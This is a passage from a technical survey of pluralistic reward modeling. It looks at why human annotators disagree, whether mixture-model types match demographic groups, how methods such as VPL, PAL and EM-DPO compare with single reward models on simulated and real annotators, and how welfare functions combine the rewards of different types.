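| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreements have about 1.6 causes on average. Each cause's share also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals account for a much larger share of disagreements there.

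Newer studies use language models to find the criteria in much larger datasets. An early example, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), derives written principles from preference labels and tests them with AI annotators. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different reasons and grouped them into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity came up in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, and conciseness and relevance in 15% each. Humor and engagement mattered for questions about the arts and humanities but hardly at all for computer science, so part of the variation in criteria depends on the prompt.

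The 21 categories cover 89% of the reasons GPT-4o listed. The abstract describes them as covering over 89% of preference variation across individuals, but the analysis did not compare individuals. As a check, 50 people selected the likely reasons for other people's choices from a list, and they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. This shows that the reasons are plausible, but someone who chose a clear, thorough and accurate answer may have cared about only one of those qualities.

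*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) adds guesses about the hidden criterion to the training data. GPT-4o labels each comparison on five dimensions, such as tone and informativeness, so the criterion becomes observed if the guess is right.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract features from the responses themselves with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a text's embedding as a small number of active features. They then describe in plain language the features that predict choices. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. On Community Alignment, which has annotator identifiers, Movva and colleagues improved predictions by giving each annotator their own weights on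 the subjective features. This suggests a middle case, in which people share a list of criteria but consistently weight them differently.

### Telling criteria from values

One test is to compare how often annotators agree with themselves to how often they agree with each other. With the two stable necklace types, a person who sees the same pair again repeats their choice 82% of the time, while two random people agree 51% of the time. If everyone switches criteria at random, both figures are 51%. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured only how often participants agreed with themselves, so it cannot show whether they were of different types.

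People may also remember a pair or have a firm opinion about that pair alone. Using new pairs with the same contrast avoids this problem. Suppose each annotator sees 20 pairs that set a short answer against a detailed one. If everyone switches criteria at random, the number of short answers each person chooses has a variance of about 5. With the two stable types, the variance is about 63, because most people choose the short answer close to 18 times or close to 2 times.

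When one person's labels vary, the cause can still be either switching between criteria or noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts and responses scored by the same annotator, and counted score differences of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Such differences were routine for the typical annotator, not just for a few unreliable ones. Developers can test for switching by including pairs in which one answer is better on every criterion. Someone who switches from accuracy to brevity will still choose an answer that is both more accurate and shorter, whereas a careless annotator will sometimes choose the worse one.

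Language models used as annotators provide indirect evidence about ambiguity. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people coded each text. When two of them disagreed, models agreed less with the third person and with one another, and most were more sensitive to small changes in the instructions. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the text or the codebook. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that every pair of models it tested disagreed on the safety labels of 10–20% of samples, even within the same model family. Neither result rules out differences in values as a cause, since models learn from text written by people who disagree.

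A more direct test is to randomly assign annotators to the old or the clarified instructions and have both groups judge the same pairs. If annotators given the clarified instructions disagree less with one another, that may be because the new wording resolved a misunderstanding or because they were simply told to set their own values aside. Developers can distinguish these by asking annotators which answer is more accurate, which is shorter and which is better overall. Annotators who agree on the first two questions but consistently split on the third understand the criteria the same way but weigh them differently.

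The remedy depends on why the labels differ. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates labels that annotators assign for invalid reasons, such as misread instructions, from different labels that are all valid. Better guidelines can fix the misreadings. If two batches had different instructions, developers can record which instructions each comparison followed. If the right criterion depends on the user's request, they can supply that context to the reward model, as MiCRo does.

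When annotators disagree because they hold different values, someone has to decide whose preferences count and how much. Halpern and colleagues argue that anyone who fits one reward to such data has already made that decision, in effect by Borda count, without stating it. Guidelines can also hide the decision. If developers instruct annotators always to prefer a refusal on a disputed request, the labels will agree even though some people still want an answer.

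## Do the learned types match demographic or value groups?

Researchers often present mixture models as a way to protect under-represented groups. Chakraborty and colleagues cite differences in preference by race, ethnicity, age and gender, while Chidambaram and colleagues cite cultural, political and geographical factors. Neither method takes any of these attributes as input, so a learned type may group people who prefer bullet points, regardless of their background or values. Chakraborty and colleagues also list causes of disagreement that need not depend on demographics, such as differences in expertise and ambiguous wording.

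### Measuring the match

Suppose a mixture model sorts 1,000 annotators into the short-answer and detail types from the necklace example, and a survey adds their ages.

| | Under 40 | 40 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer type | 340 | 260 | 600 |
| Detail type | 160 | 240 | 400 |

The adjusted Rand index compares two ways of grouping people by counting pairs. Here 132,700 pairs of annotators share both a type and an age group. If type and age were unrelated, the expected number would be about 129,620. The index takes as its maximum the average of the number of pairs that share a type and the number that share an age group, which is 254,500. This gives

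$$\frac{132{,}700-129{,}620}{254{,}500-129{,}620}\approx 0.025,$$

where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Mutual information measures how much learning one grouping reduces uncertainty about the other. Knowing an annotator's age group reduces uncertainty about their type from 0.971 bits to 0.952 bits on average, or by about 2%.

Variance explained is the share of the variation in an outcome that comes from differences between group averages. Age explains 2.7% of the variance in type membership. At their usual rates, one type picks the short answer over the detailed one 90% of the time, and the other type does so 10% of the time. For a single choice at these rates, age explains 1.7% of the variance and type explains 63%.

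All three measures are low, but the age difference is real. The short-answer type includes 68% of younger annotators and 52% of older ones, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million samples. Age still doesn't help much in predicting an individual annotator's type, because the short-answer type is the best guess for both age groups. That guess is right 60% of the time with or without the survey.

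The adjusted Rand index can be low even when types match groups well. If each of two equal groups splits into two equal types of its own, the index is only 0.5, although a person's type identifies their group exactly. Having few choices per annotator also lowers the index, because more people are assigned to the wrong type. With three choices each, as in the earlier example, 22% are misassigned, and the index would be about 0.32 even if the true types coincided exactly with two equal age groups.

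### Groups built into simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their clustering algorithm on two groups they had created by prompting GPT-4, and it recovered both. The algorithm's success is not evidence that real annotators form such groups, or that any such groups would match racial or age groups.

Chidambaram and colleagues start from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of opinion polls, but they also simulate the annotators. A simulated Mexican annotator picks each answer with the probability found in the Mexican poll. Asked about using the army against drug traffickers, the annotator supports it with probability 84%, opposes it with probability 13%, and otherwise refuses to answer or doesn't know. The answer picked becomes the preferred response, and a random other option becomes the rejected one.

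This procedure removes the differences between people in the same country. Suppose half of a country's population gives the religious answer to every question about family and law, and the other half gives the secular one. The poll shows 50% on each question, so the procedure picks each simulated citizen's answer to each question separately, with even odds. The simulated data no longer contains the two real types, and country is the only stable difference left for the algorithm to find.

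EM-DPO had larger reward margins than policies trained on the true country labels, and Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found latent structure within those labels. But if the simulation drew each answer independently, as its description implies, people from the same country had no stable differences in preference, and the larger margins would need another explanation.

### How groups of real annotators differ

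Chakraborty and colleagues support their claim about demographic groups partly with DICES, a 2023 dataset in which many people rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. Few datasets have this overlap, which is needed to check whether disagreement over an item follows group lines. If a group makes up 10% of annotators and ten people judge each item, only 26% of items have two or more judges from that group.

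*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tests whether demographic attributes partly explain polarized labels of toxicity and hate speech. Its results match earlier findings that ethnic background is a systematic source of disagreement. For religion and for opinions about toxicity, the differences grow as groups get further apart. In the one dataset that identifies transgender annotators, they showed the highest polarization despite their small number. The analysis excluded some groups because no polarized item had more than one annotator from them, so the people max-min methods are meant to protect may be the hardest to study.

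*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also finds group differences in hate-speech labels. Its model learns a vector for each annotator's combination of demographic attributes and pushes apart the vectors of annotators who consistently disagree. White and nonwhite annotators ended up in distinct regions, and income groups partly separated. But because the model starts from demographic attributes, its vectors are a poor guide to how much people with the same attributes differ.

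Group membership may predict preferences between chatbot responses less well than it predicts judgments of hate speech. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded their demographics and stated values. Participants rated responses from 21 language models in conversations on topics they chose. Model rankings varied somewhat by region. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, one Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But rankings from random samples of 100 people were also noisy, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

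Identity also had some influence on what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how much each demographic attribute changed the probability of choosing each topic. They found that 11% of the estimates were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. This complicates any comparison between types and groups in PRISM, because a mixture model could separate people by topic and produce types that look like age groups.

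But people from different backgrounds often asked about the same things. Kirk and colleagues found one set of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, written by seven religious and seven irreligious people. Across such sets, people still differed in which responses they preferred.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that all the demographic groups recorded chose actions expressing a personality trait at similar rates. Ten people judged each everyday scenario, choosing between an action that expressed the trait and one that did not. However, most participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and similar overall rates could hide differences between groups in particular situations. For example, one group might favor assertiveness at work and another at home.

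None of these results measures how much of the variance in people's ratings comes from age, gender, country or politics. Kirk and colleagues report a regression that explained 6% of the variance in PRISM scores, but its predictors were formatting and refusals, which are features of the responses rather than the people.

### Values within countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* directly compares preferences with values in a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and picked one of four responses to each. On most prompts, one response reflected one pole of a value dimension, another the opposite pole, and a third was balanced. The two main dimensions were traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

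In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values, so nationality is a poor substitute for asking people what they want. The scores also had a single peak near the balanced position. This fits a continuous latent vector better than a few discrete types, though it doesn't rule types out. If the prompts were evenly divided, each score averages only about seven answers, so groups centered at 0.35 and 0.65 on a 0-to-1 scale could blur into one peak.

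Types can only reflect differences that the available responses bring out. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's value scores. Four independent samples from one model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average. Religious and secular annotators may choose alike if all four responses are secular, and a mixture model will then sort them by something else, such as their preferences about length. A model may therefore fail to find value groups because the responses are too similar, even when the annotators' values differ.

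To remedy this, the researchers asked one model for four responses that represent diverse values, which raised the coverage of traditional values to 60%. They used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset. Its 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons, and a subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Developers could fit types to these choices and compare the types with the annotators' demographics using the measures above.

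Stated values are also an uncertain guide to choices. In PRISM, people's general statements about what matters in a language model correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular response. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the correlation.

### Why group averages say little about individuals

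The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group's average. In the age example, it would mean assuming that everyone under 40 prefers short answers, which is wrong for 32% of them. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help predict how individual annotators label toxic content. They added layers for demographic groups to models that predict each annotator's labels, but this did not significantly improve performance. They conclude that individual labeling depends on much more than demographics.

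Groups could still differ despite this result, because demographic information may be redundant once a model has a person's earlier choices. Before any choices, the probability of being the short-answer type is 0.68 for a younger annotator and 0.52 for an older one. After each chooses the short answer twice, it is 0.99 for both. Demographics are therefore most useful for annotators with no record, and a test on annotators with long records might not show that benefit.

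In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to predict which response real PRISM users preferred. They gave it either no information about the user, the user's demographics, or selected examples of the user's earlier choices. Accuracy was low in all three conditions because they kept only pairs of responses on which several models disagreed.

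| Predicting model | No user information | Demographics | Earlier choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% |

Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.25 percentage points. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a user's history is more valuable than demographics. The largest model's results support this, but the smallest model gained 3.3 points from demographics and nothing from earlier choices. The test also depends on how well a language model can guess someone's preferred answer from their age or religion, so it may understate what a model trained on demographic data could learn.

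### Clustering people first

A more direct approach is to cluster annotators without using demographics and then look at who is in each cluster. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) did this with 57 annotators of texts about canceling, the public shaming of people for offensive behavior. Grouping them by their scores on five moral foundations gave clusters of 41 and 16 people. The smaller cluster included 32% of the women and 20% of the men, and the two generations were evenly spread. The paper describes the gender distribution as uniform, but the sample is too small to distinguish equal shares from a substantial gap. A 12-point difference is only about one standard error, even if half the sample were women.

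Annotators' stakeholder roles showed a clearer pattern across the clusters than gender or generation did. Because the clusters came from moral scores, they show how value groups relate to demographic groups, but not whether types fitted to annotators' choices would match either.

Clusters fitted to labels can reflect annotators' thresholds for applying a label, which may not match their demographic or value groups. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used K-means to group 348 annotators of English texts. The three clusters labeled 22%, 44% and 64% of texts as sexist, so they differ mainly in this threshold. The difference could come from values, experience or a different reading of the instructions. Paired comparisons remove some of this variation because an annotator has to pick one response and can't approve or reject both. But a similar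 threshold could still affect whether people prefer a refusal to an answer on a borderline request.

The number of clusters also depended partly on judgment. For annotators of Spanish texts, the silhouette score favored two clusters, but one would have combined people who labeled anywhere from 7% to 89% of texts as sexist. The researchers chose three, so any comparison with demographic groups would depend on that choice.

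Ryan and colleagues had a language model write a short persona for each user from that user's choices, then clustered the personas of Chatbot Arena users. The largest clusters were analytical depth (93 personas), structured information (82), curious learning (79) and accuracy (73), while social and environmental concerns had only 8. These clusters reflect tastes in style and content, not demographic groups. On PRISM, where users had written what they wanted from a model, the largest model's personas matched the right user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's 46–47% of the time. The personas captured some of what people say they want, but little that distinguished one user from another.

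### What max-min over types protects

Max-min methods choose the policy whose worst-off type gets the highest reward. This gives named groups some protection even if they don't match the types. Let $R_k(\pi)$ be the average reward of type $k$ under policy $\pi$, and $P(k\mid g)$ the share of group $g$ that belongs to type $k$. If everyone in a type has the same reward function, and rewards are comparable across types, the group's average reward is

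$$\sum_k P(k\mid g)\,R_k(\pi)\;\ge\;\min_k R_k(\pi).$$

An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so raising the reward of the worst-off type raises a floor under every group.

The max-min policy protects the worst-off type, but that protection fails when people in the same type want different things. In the college-admissions example, students from high-income families would rather not read about the Pell Grant. Nearly every comparison involves length and few involve the grant, so a model with two types will probably separate students who like short answers from those who like detail. If low-income students are spread evenly across both types, they are a minority in each. Both fitted rewards then favor leaving out the grant, so the max-min policy omits it, and low-income students lose the same information as under a single reward.

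Max-min can also make a named group worse off when the types are accurate. In the age example, suppose an answer is worth 1 to the type that prefers it and 0 to the other. A policy that always gives the short answer satisfies 68% of younger people and 52% of older ones, but nobody in the detail type. The max-min policy gives each answer half the time, which satisfies half of each type and half of each age group. Both age groups are therefore worse off on average than if the policy always gave the short answer. Applying max-min to the age groups instead would keep the short answer.

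Which policy is fairer depends on why a group deserves protection. People who like detailed answers have a claim to protection because the first policy never gives them what they want. A group defined by ethnicity or income may have a further claim because it has faced discrimination or has more to lose from a bad answer, and neither can be inferred from annotators' choices alone.

Averages over the whole population can hide such losses. In an experiment with PRISM, Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people, let each group select its favorite model, and measured how well that model suited others. In the US sample, the models selected by groups of white participants tended to suit the population as a whole better than those selected by representative groups, but suited non-white people less well. A developer who wants to protect a specific group therefore has to measure results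 for that group, which requires demographic data from at least some people.

The argument for basing types on choices is that it avoids stereotyping. A developer who assigns preferences by age or ethnicity treats people as typical members of a group, and many are not. With a choice-based type, an older annotator who keeps picking short answers gets short answers. Developers also don't need to collect sensitive information or decide in advance which divisions matter. Chidambaram and colleagues consider that decision difficult because so many hidden factors shape preferences. For a related reason, Kirk and colleagues didn't rely only on demographic categories in PRISM and asked participants to describe their values in their own words.

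Even if developers leave demographics out of training, a type can still contain most members of an ethnic group, and if its reward model is poor, that group gets worse answers. Developers can use demographic data only after fitting, to check how each group fares. The check can use each person's own ratings, so it doesn't require assuming that members of a group want the same thing.

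## How much better these models predict preferences

A mixture model can sort annotators into types and still predict their choices no better than a single reward model. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher reward to the response the annotator chose. On simulated annotators, latent-variable models have beaten a single reward model by up to 37 percentage points. On real annotators the gains are much smaller, and in one test by outside researchers the single reward model did better.

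### What a fair test needs

Both models should train on the same comparisons and start from the same language model. Otherwise, a gain may come from more data or a larger network. The cleanest test is to fit one architecture twice, first with one annotator type and then with several, so that only the number of types changes.

The test should also hold out whole annotators, show the model a few of each one's comparisons, and score it on the rest. Testing on annotators from the training data doesn't measure how well the model would predict a new person's preferences. The annotators should be real, because simulated ones belong to exactly the types the researchers had in mind.

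Even a perfect model would make mistakes, because people are inconsistent. Suppose someone picks a given response with probability $p$ each time they see a pair, and let $u=|2p-1|$. They repeat their choice with probability $(1+u^2)/2$, and the best possible prediction is right with probability $(1+u)/2$. In the three-day retest described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices, so $u^2$ averaged 0.36. The average of $u$ is therefore between 0.36 and 0.6, and the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if people are equally unsure about every pair, and 68% if they are certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest.

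The possible gain over a single reward also has a limit. Suppose two types prefer opposite responses on a share $d$ of the test pairs, the smaller type has mixture weight $w$, and everyone picks their preferred response with probability $p$. The single reward follows the majority. A model that puts a share $e$ of annotators in the wrong type then gains

$$d\,(2p-1)\,(w-e)$$

in accuracy. If two equally common types disagree on every pair and never make errors, the gain can reach 50 points. If the model misplaces more people than the minority contains, it does worse than the single reward.

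### Simulated annotators with opposite preferences

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL under nearly the most favorable conditions. In their Pets data, two simulated users both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each animal, and each comparison is between sentences about two different animals. On comparisons between dogs and cats, VPL is right 100% of the time and the single reward 63.3%. Across all six pairings of animals, VPL's lead falls to 5.1 points because the users agree on the other five.

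UltraFeedback-P starts from 64,000 pairs of responses with separate scores for four qualities. In the two-type version, one user always picks the more helpful response and the other picks the more honest one. The researchers removed the pairs on which the users agreed or were undecided, leaving about 4,000. With equally many labels from each user, no single reward can exceed 50% accuracy on these pairs. The single reward scored 49.8% with GPT-2 and 47.2% with Llama 2, while VPL scored 74.8% and 76.4%.

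The distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues did no better than chance on these data. They can represent the disagreement but have no information about which user's preferences they are predicting.

VPL's lead was 8.0 points in the four-type version, where the researchers removed only pairs on which all four users agreed or the given user had no preference. Poddar and colleagues describe their language results as an improvement of 10–25%, but the gains over a single reward model range from 5.1 to 36.7 points. The size of the lead depends heavily on which pairs are removed. If both models did equally well on the other pairs, a 25-point lead on 4,000 of 64,000 pairs would be a lead of about 1.6 points overall, or somewhat more with ties left out.

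A run with only the honesty user gives a rough estimate of the best achievable accuracy. The single reward reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%, so the latent vector did not reduce accuracy when there was only one type of user. If the other qualities are about as easy to predict as honesty, VPL came close to this level with two types of user, but with four it closed only about a third of the gap between the single reward and this level.

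These tests provide little evidence of how well the models predict new people's preferences. The two-type data have only two users, who appear in both training and testing, and with Llama 2 the encoder saw their answers to the same 16 questions. The encoder could have learned to recognize those answers without learning anything general about preferences. The original gain may also depend on details of the data or training, since VPL only matched a single reward model in Kim and Kim's two-type tests, even when it didn't collapse.

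*PAL* offers a cleaner comparison because it fits the same network with one prototype and with two. It uses the Reddit summaries labeled by length, which Li and colleagues prepared from ten annotators with at least 1,000 comparisons each. The majority prefers longer summaries. *PAL* reports that PAL-B's accuracy rose from 60.0% with one prototype to 92.8% with two when the underlying 350-million-parameter language model was also trained.

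The features have to capture what the types disagree about. A second prototype raised PAL-A's accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.9% when the same language model stayed frozen. PAL-A reached 73.0% with frozen embeddings from a different model, DistilBERT.

The PAL paper also tested 31 new users, whose choices it had relabeled by length in the same way. After ten comparisons from each, PAL-B was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a single DPO model. The 36% improvement for new users claimed in the abstract is relative to an earlier personalized method that treats all new users alike and so could not adapt to them. On real judgments of summaries, extra prototypes hardly improved accuracy.

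On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated images, PAL scored 70.0% and PickScore, an existing single reward, scored 68.0% on test pairs that were not in PickScore's training data. PAL used only one prototype, so it was also a single reward, and these results are not evidence for types. The researchers suspect that strict rating guidelines had removed most of the diversity from the data.

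They therefore made a version called Pick-a-Filter, in which one group of users prefers images with a red tint and the other prefers a blue tint. When every pair had a tinted image, PAL was right 95.2% of the time and the single reward 75.4%. In the Persona experiment, the simulated users answered between 75 and 1,000 questions each and never made an error, which helps explain PAL's perfect score.

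### Why margins can rise without accuracy

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on milder differences, using the simulated GlobalOpinionQA respondents described earlier. The test set has 400 users with 32 questions each. These are reworded training questions, so the test does not measure how well the models predict answers to new questions.

The table compares EM-DPO with a single DPO model and with separate models trained on the true country labels. The margin is the average difference in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response.

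| Country | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, EM-DPO | Accuracy, true labels | Margin, one model | Margin, EM-DPO | Margin, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.681 | 0.710 | 0.703 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Indonesia | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.30 |
| Mexico | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.738 | 1.19 | 1.56 | 1.23 |
| Pakistan | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.779 | 1.19 | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| Mean | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.740 | 1.03 | 1.38 | 1.11 |

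EM-DPO is more accurate than the single model for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, with a mean gain of about half a point. Britain has only about 1,900 test choices, so its accuracy alone has a sampling error of about ±2 points. Using the true country labels raises mean accuracy by only one point, so even perfect clustering by country would have helped little.

The margins, however, rise in all four countries, by 29% to 39%. Margins and accuracy can change differently because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, while the margin also depends on how much higher that reward is.

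Better predictions can raise the margin without changing the accuracy. Suppose 84% of people in one country support a policy and 60% do in another, and the test has equally many people from each. A single model learns the pooled rate of 72%, while separate models learn each country's own rate. Both approaches always predict support, so both are right 72% of the time. But the separate models have reward gaps of 1.66 and 0.41, while the single model has a gap of 0.94 for both countries. The average margin is 0.60 with separate models and 0.42 with one.

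Overconfidence can have the same effect. Suppose a model has a reward gap of 1 on every pair and is right 75% of the time, so its average margin is 0.5. Multiplying its rewards by five raises the margin to 2.5 and leaves the accuracy unchanged, but makes the predicted probabilities much worse. The average log-likelihood falls from −0.56 to −1.26, below the −0.69 that a model would get by giving every response a probability of one half.

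EM-DPO's average margin is 24% larger than the margin with true country labels, although the simulation has no stable differences between people in the same country. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation. Log-likelihood on held-out choices would be a better test than the margin, because it rewards well-judged confidence and penalizes confident mistakes.

Reporting only the best policy for each country also raises EM-DPO's margins. If four policies had the same true margin and their measured margins differed only by independent random errors, the best would still score about one standard deviation above the average.

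### Tests on real annotators

Ryan and colleagues tested VPL and PAL on comparisons made by real chatbot users. They developed neither method but propose a competing one that writes personas. Their benchmark contains 723 people from PRISM, with a median of 22 comparisons each, and 131 from Chatbot Arena, with a median of 7. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five language models tended to disagree. Half of the people are in the test set and not in the training set.

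A Bradley-Terry model without personalization was more accurate than both VPL and PAL on both datasets and at two model sizes. On PRISM, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for VPL and 54.2% for PAL. Its lead ranged from 3.4 to 13.4 points across the eight comparisons, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in only two of them.

However, the single reward had more training data because it could use comparisons that the filters had removed. This gave it about 43,500 comparisons from PRISM and 23,000 from Chatbot Arena. VPL and PAL need several comparisons from each person, and the benchmark's training set has only 280 people from PRISM and 23 from Chatbot Arena. Twenty-three people are too few to learn how tastes vary in a population. The results show that a developer with this data would do better to train a single reward on all of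 it, but they don't show that a latent vector makes predictions worse when the models train on the same data.

Another experiment by Ryan and colleagues is closer to an equal test. They retrained the single reward on the same comparisons, but added a written persona to the prompt for each person with enough data. Across three model sizes and two datasets, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, well within the margin of error. Like a latent vector, a persona summarizes a person's earlier choices. Either such short records of choices contain little information that would improve a good single reward, or the personas failed to capture that information.

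It is also unclear how much these models could have improved predictions. Language models can disagree about a pair because people have different tastes or because the two responses are about equally good. In the second case, a person's choice may be close to random. People in both datasets wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same pair. Without repeated comparisons, it is also unknown how consistent each person's choices are, which limits how accurately any model can predict them.

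### What predicts a gain

The next table collects the results. Accuracies are percentages, and gains are calculated from the unrounded figures. "Own" means the method's developers ran the test, and "other" means Ryan and colleagues ran it. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | Annotators | Method | Single reward | Latent-variable model | Gain | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
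| Pets, dogs against cats | Simulated | VPL | 63.3 | 100 | +36.7 | Own |
| Pets, all pairs | Simulated | VPL | 94.9 | 100 | +5.1 | Own |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, GPT-2 | Simulated | VPL | 49.8 | 74.8 | +24.9 | Own |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, Llama 2 | Simulated | VPL | 47.2 | 76.4 | +29.2 | Own |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types, GPT-2 | Simulated | VPL | 53.5 | 61.5 | +8.0 | Own |
| Summaries by length, known users | Simulated | PAL | 60.0 | 92.8 | +32.9 | Own |
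| Summaries by length, new users | Simulated | PAL | 55.4 | 91.6 | +36.3 | Own |
| Pick-a-Filter | Simulated | PAL | 75.4 | 95.2 | +19.8 | Own |
| GlobalOpinionQA, four-country mean | Simulated | EM-DPO | 73.0 | 73.5 | +0.5 | Own |
| Summaries, real judgments | Real | PAL | 59.3 | 59.7 | +0.4 | Own |
| PRISM, Llama 3B | Real | VPL | 61.7 ± 1.7 | 58.3 ± 1.8 | −3.4 | Other |
| PRISM, Llama 3B | Real | PAL | 61.7 ± 1.7 | 56.8 ± 1.8 | −4.9 | Other |
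| PRISM, Llama 8B | Real | VPL | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 58.2 ± 1.8 | −6.1 | Other |
| PRISM, Llama 8B | Real | PAL | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 54.2 ± 1.7 | −10.1 | Other |
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 3B | Real | VPL | 69.0 ± 5.3 | 56.7 ± 5.8 | −12.3 | Other |
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 3B | Real | PAL | 69.0 ± 5.3 | 60.6 ± 5.6 | −8.5 | Other |
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 8B | Real | VPL | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 54.9 ± 5.7 | −13.4 | Other |
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 8B | Real | PAL | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 56.7 ± 5.8 | −11.6 | Other |

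The largest gains come from tests where users of different types have opposite preferences on most or all pairs. In Pets, adding pairs on which the users agree cuts the gain from 36.7 points to 5.1, even though VPL makes no errors in either case. In Pick-a-Filter, PAL's lead grows with the share of tinted pairs.

Ordinary preference data are less divided. Suppose two types account for all the substantive disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' two datasets (39% and 24% of pairs), the smaller type makes up 30% of people, and everyone picks their preferred response 80% of the time. By the formula above, a model that assigned everyone to the right type would gain 7.0 points on the first dataset and 4.3 on the second. If it assigned 20% of people to the wrong type, the gains would fall to 2.3 and 1.4 points. Real gains could be even smaller, because people who disagree about length may not split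 into the same groups over refusals.

The model misplaces fewer people when it has more comparisons from each person. Poddar and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the labels that VPL received about each user. VPL still outperformed the single reward model with a quarter of the labels flipped, and more comparisons per user made it more robust. With half of them flipped, the labels carried no information and VPL lost its advantage. Ten comparisons per new user were enough for PAL when users followed a strict length rule, but real people are less consistent and differ in more than one way.

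On Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues gave a language model between 2 and 15 of each person's comparisons, along with a persona written from those comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each extra comparison, and with five comparisons it was already higher than with no information about the person. This suggests that real people's comparisons contain useful information about their taste, even though the personas hardly improved a fine-tuned single reward.

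Community Alignment would allow a fairer test, because it has longer records for each annotator and prompts that many people judged. Researchers could fit the same network with one annotator type and with several, hold out whole annotators, and report accuracy separately for pairs where people agree and pairs where they disagree. Asking some annotators to repeat a few comparisons would provide the missing estimate of the highest accuracy a model could reach.

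## Combining the types' rewards into one policy

A developer who has fitted a reward for each type and wants to serve everyone with one policy has to decide whose losses to accept. A welfare function makes that decision explicit by combining the types' rewards into a single number to maximize.

### Four welfare functions and one table

Suppose type 1 makes up 70% of the population and type 2 the other 30%. Assume for now that a unit of reward means the same to both types and that a worthless answer has reward zero. The two types' rewards for three responses are as follows.

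| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Weighted sum | Weighted Nash product | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4 |

The weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k r_k$, is highest for A. The weighted Nash product, $\prod_k r_k^{w_k}$, is highest for B. Max-min compares only the lowest rewards, so B and C tie. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-lowest rewards, and C wins because 8 is more than 7. But this counts each type once, regardless of how many people belong to it. If leximin counts each person instead, B wins, because 30% of people get the lowest reward under B, compared with 70% under C.

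The power mean links these rules:

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_k w_k r_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The weighted power mean of the types' rewards is their weighted sum at $p=1$, becomes the weighted Nash product as $p$ approaches 0, and becomes the lowest reward as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Lowering $p$ gives more priority to the types that are worse off. In the table, the best response changes from A to B at about $p=0.36$.

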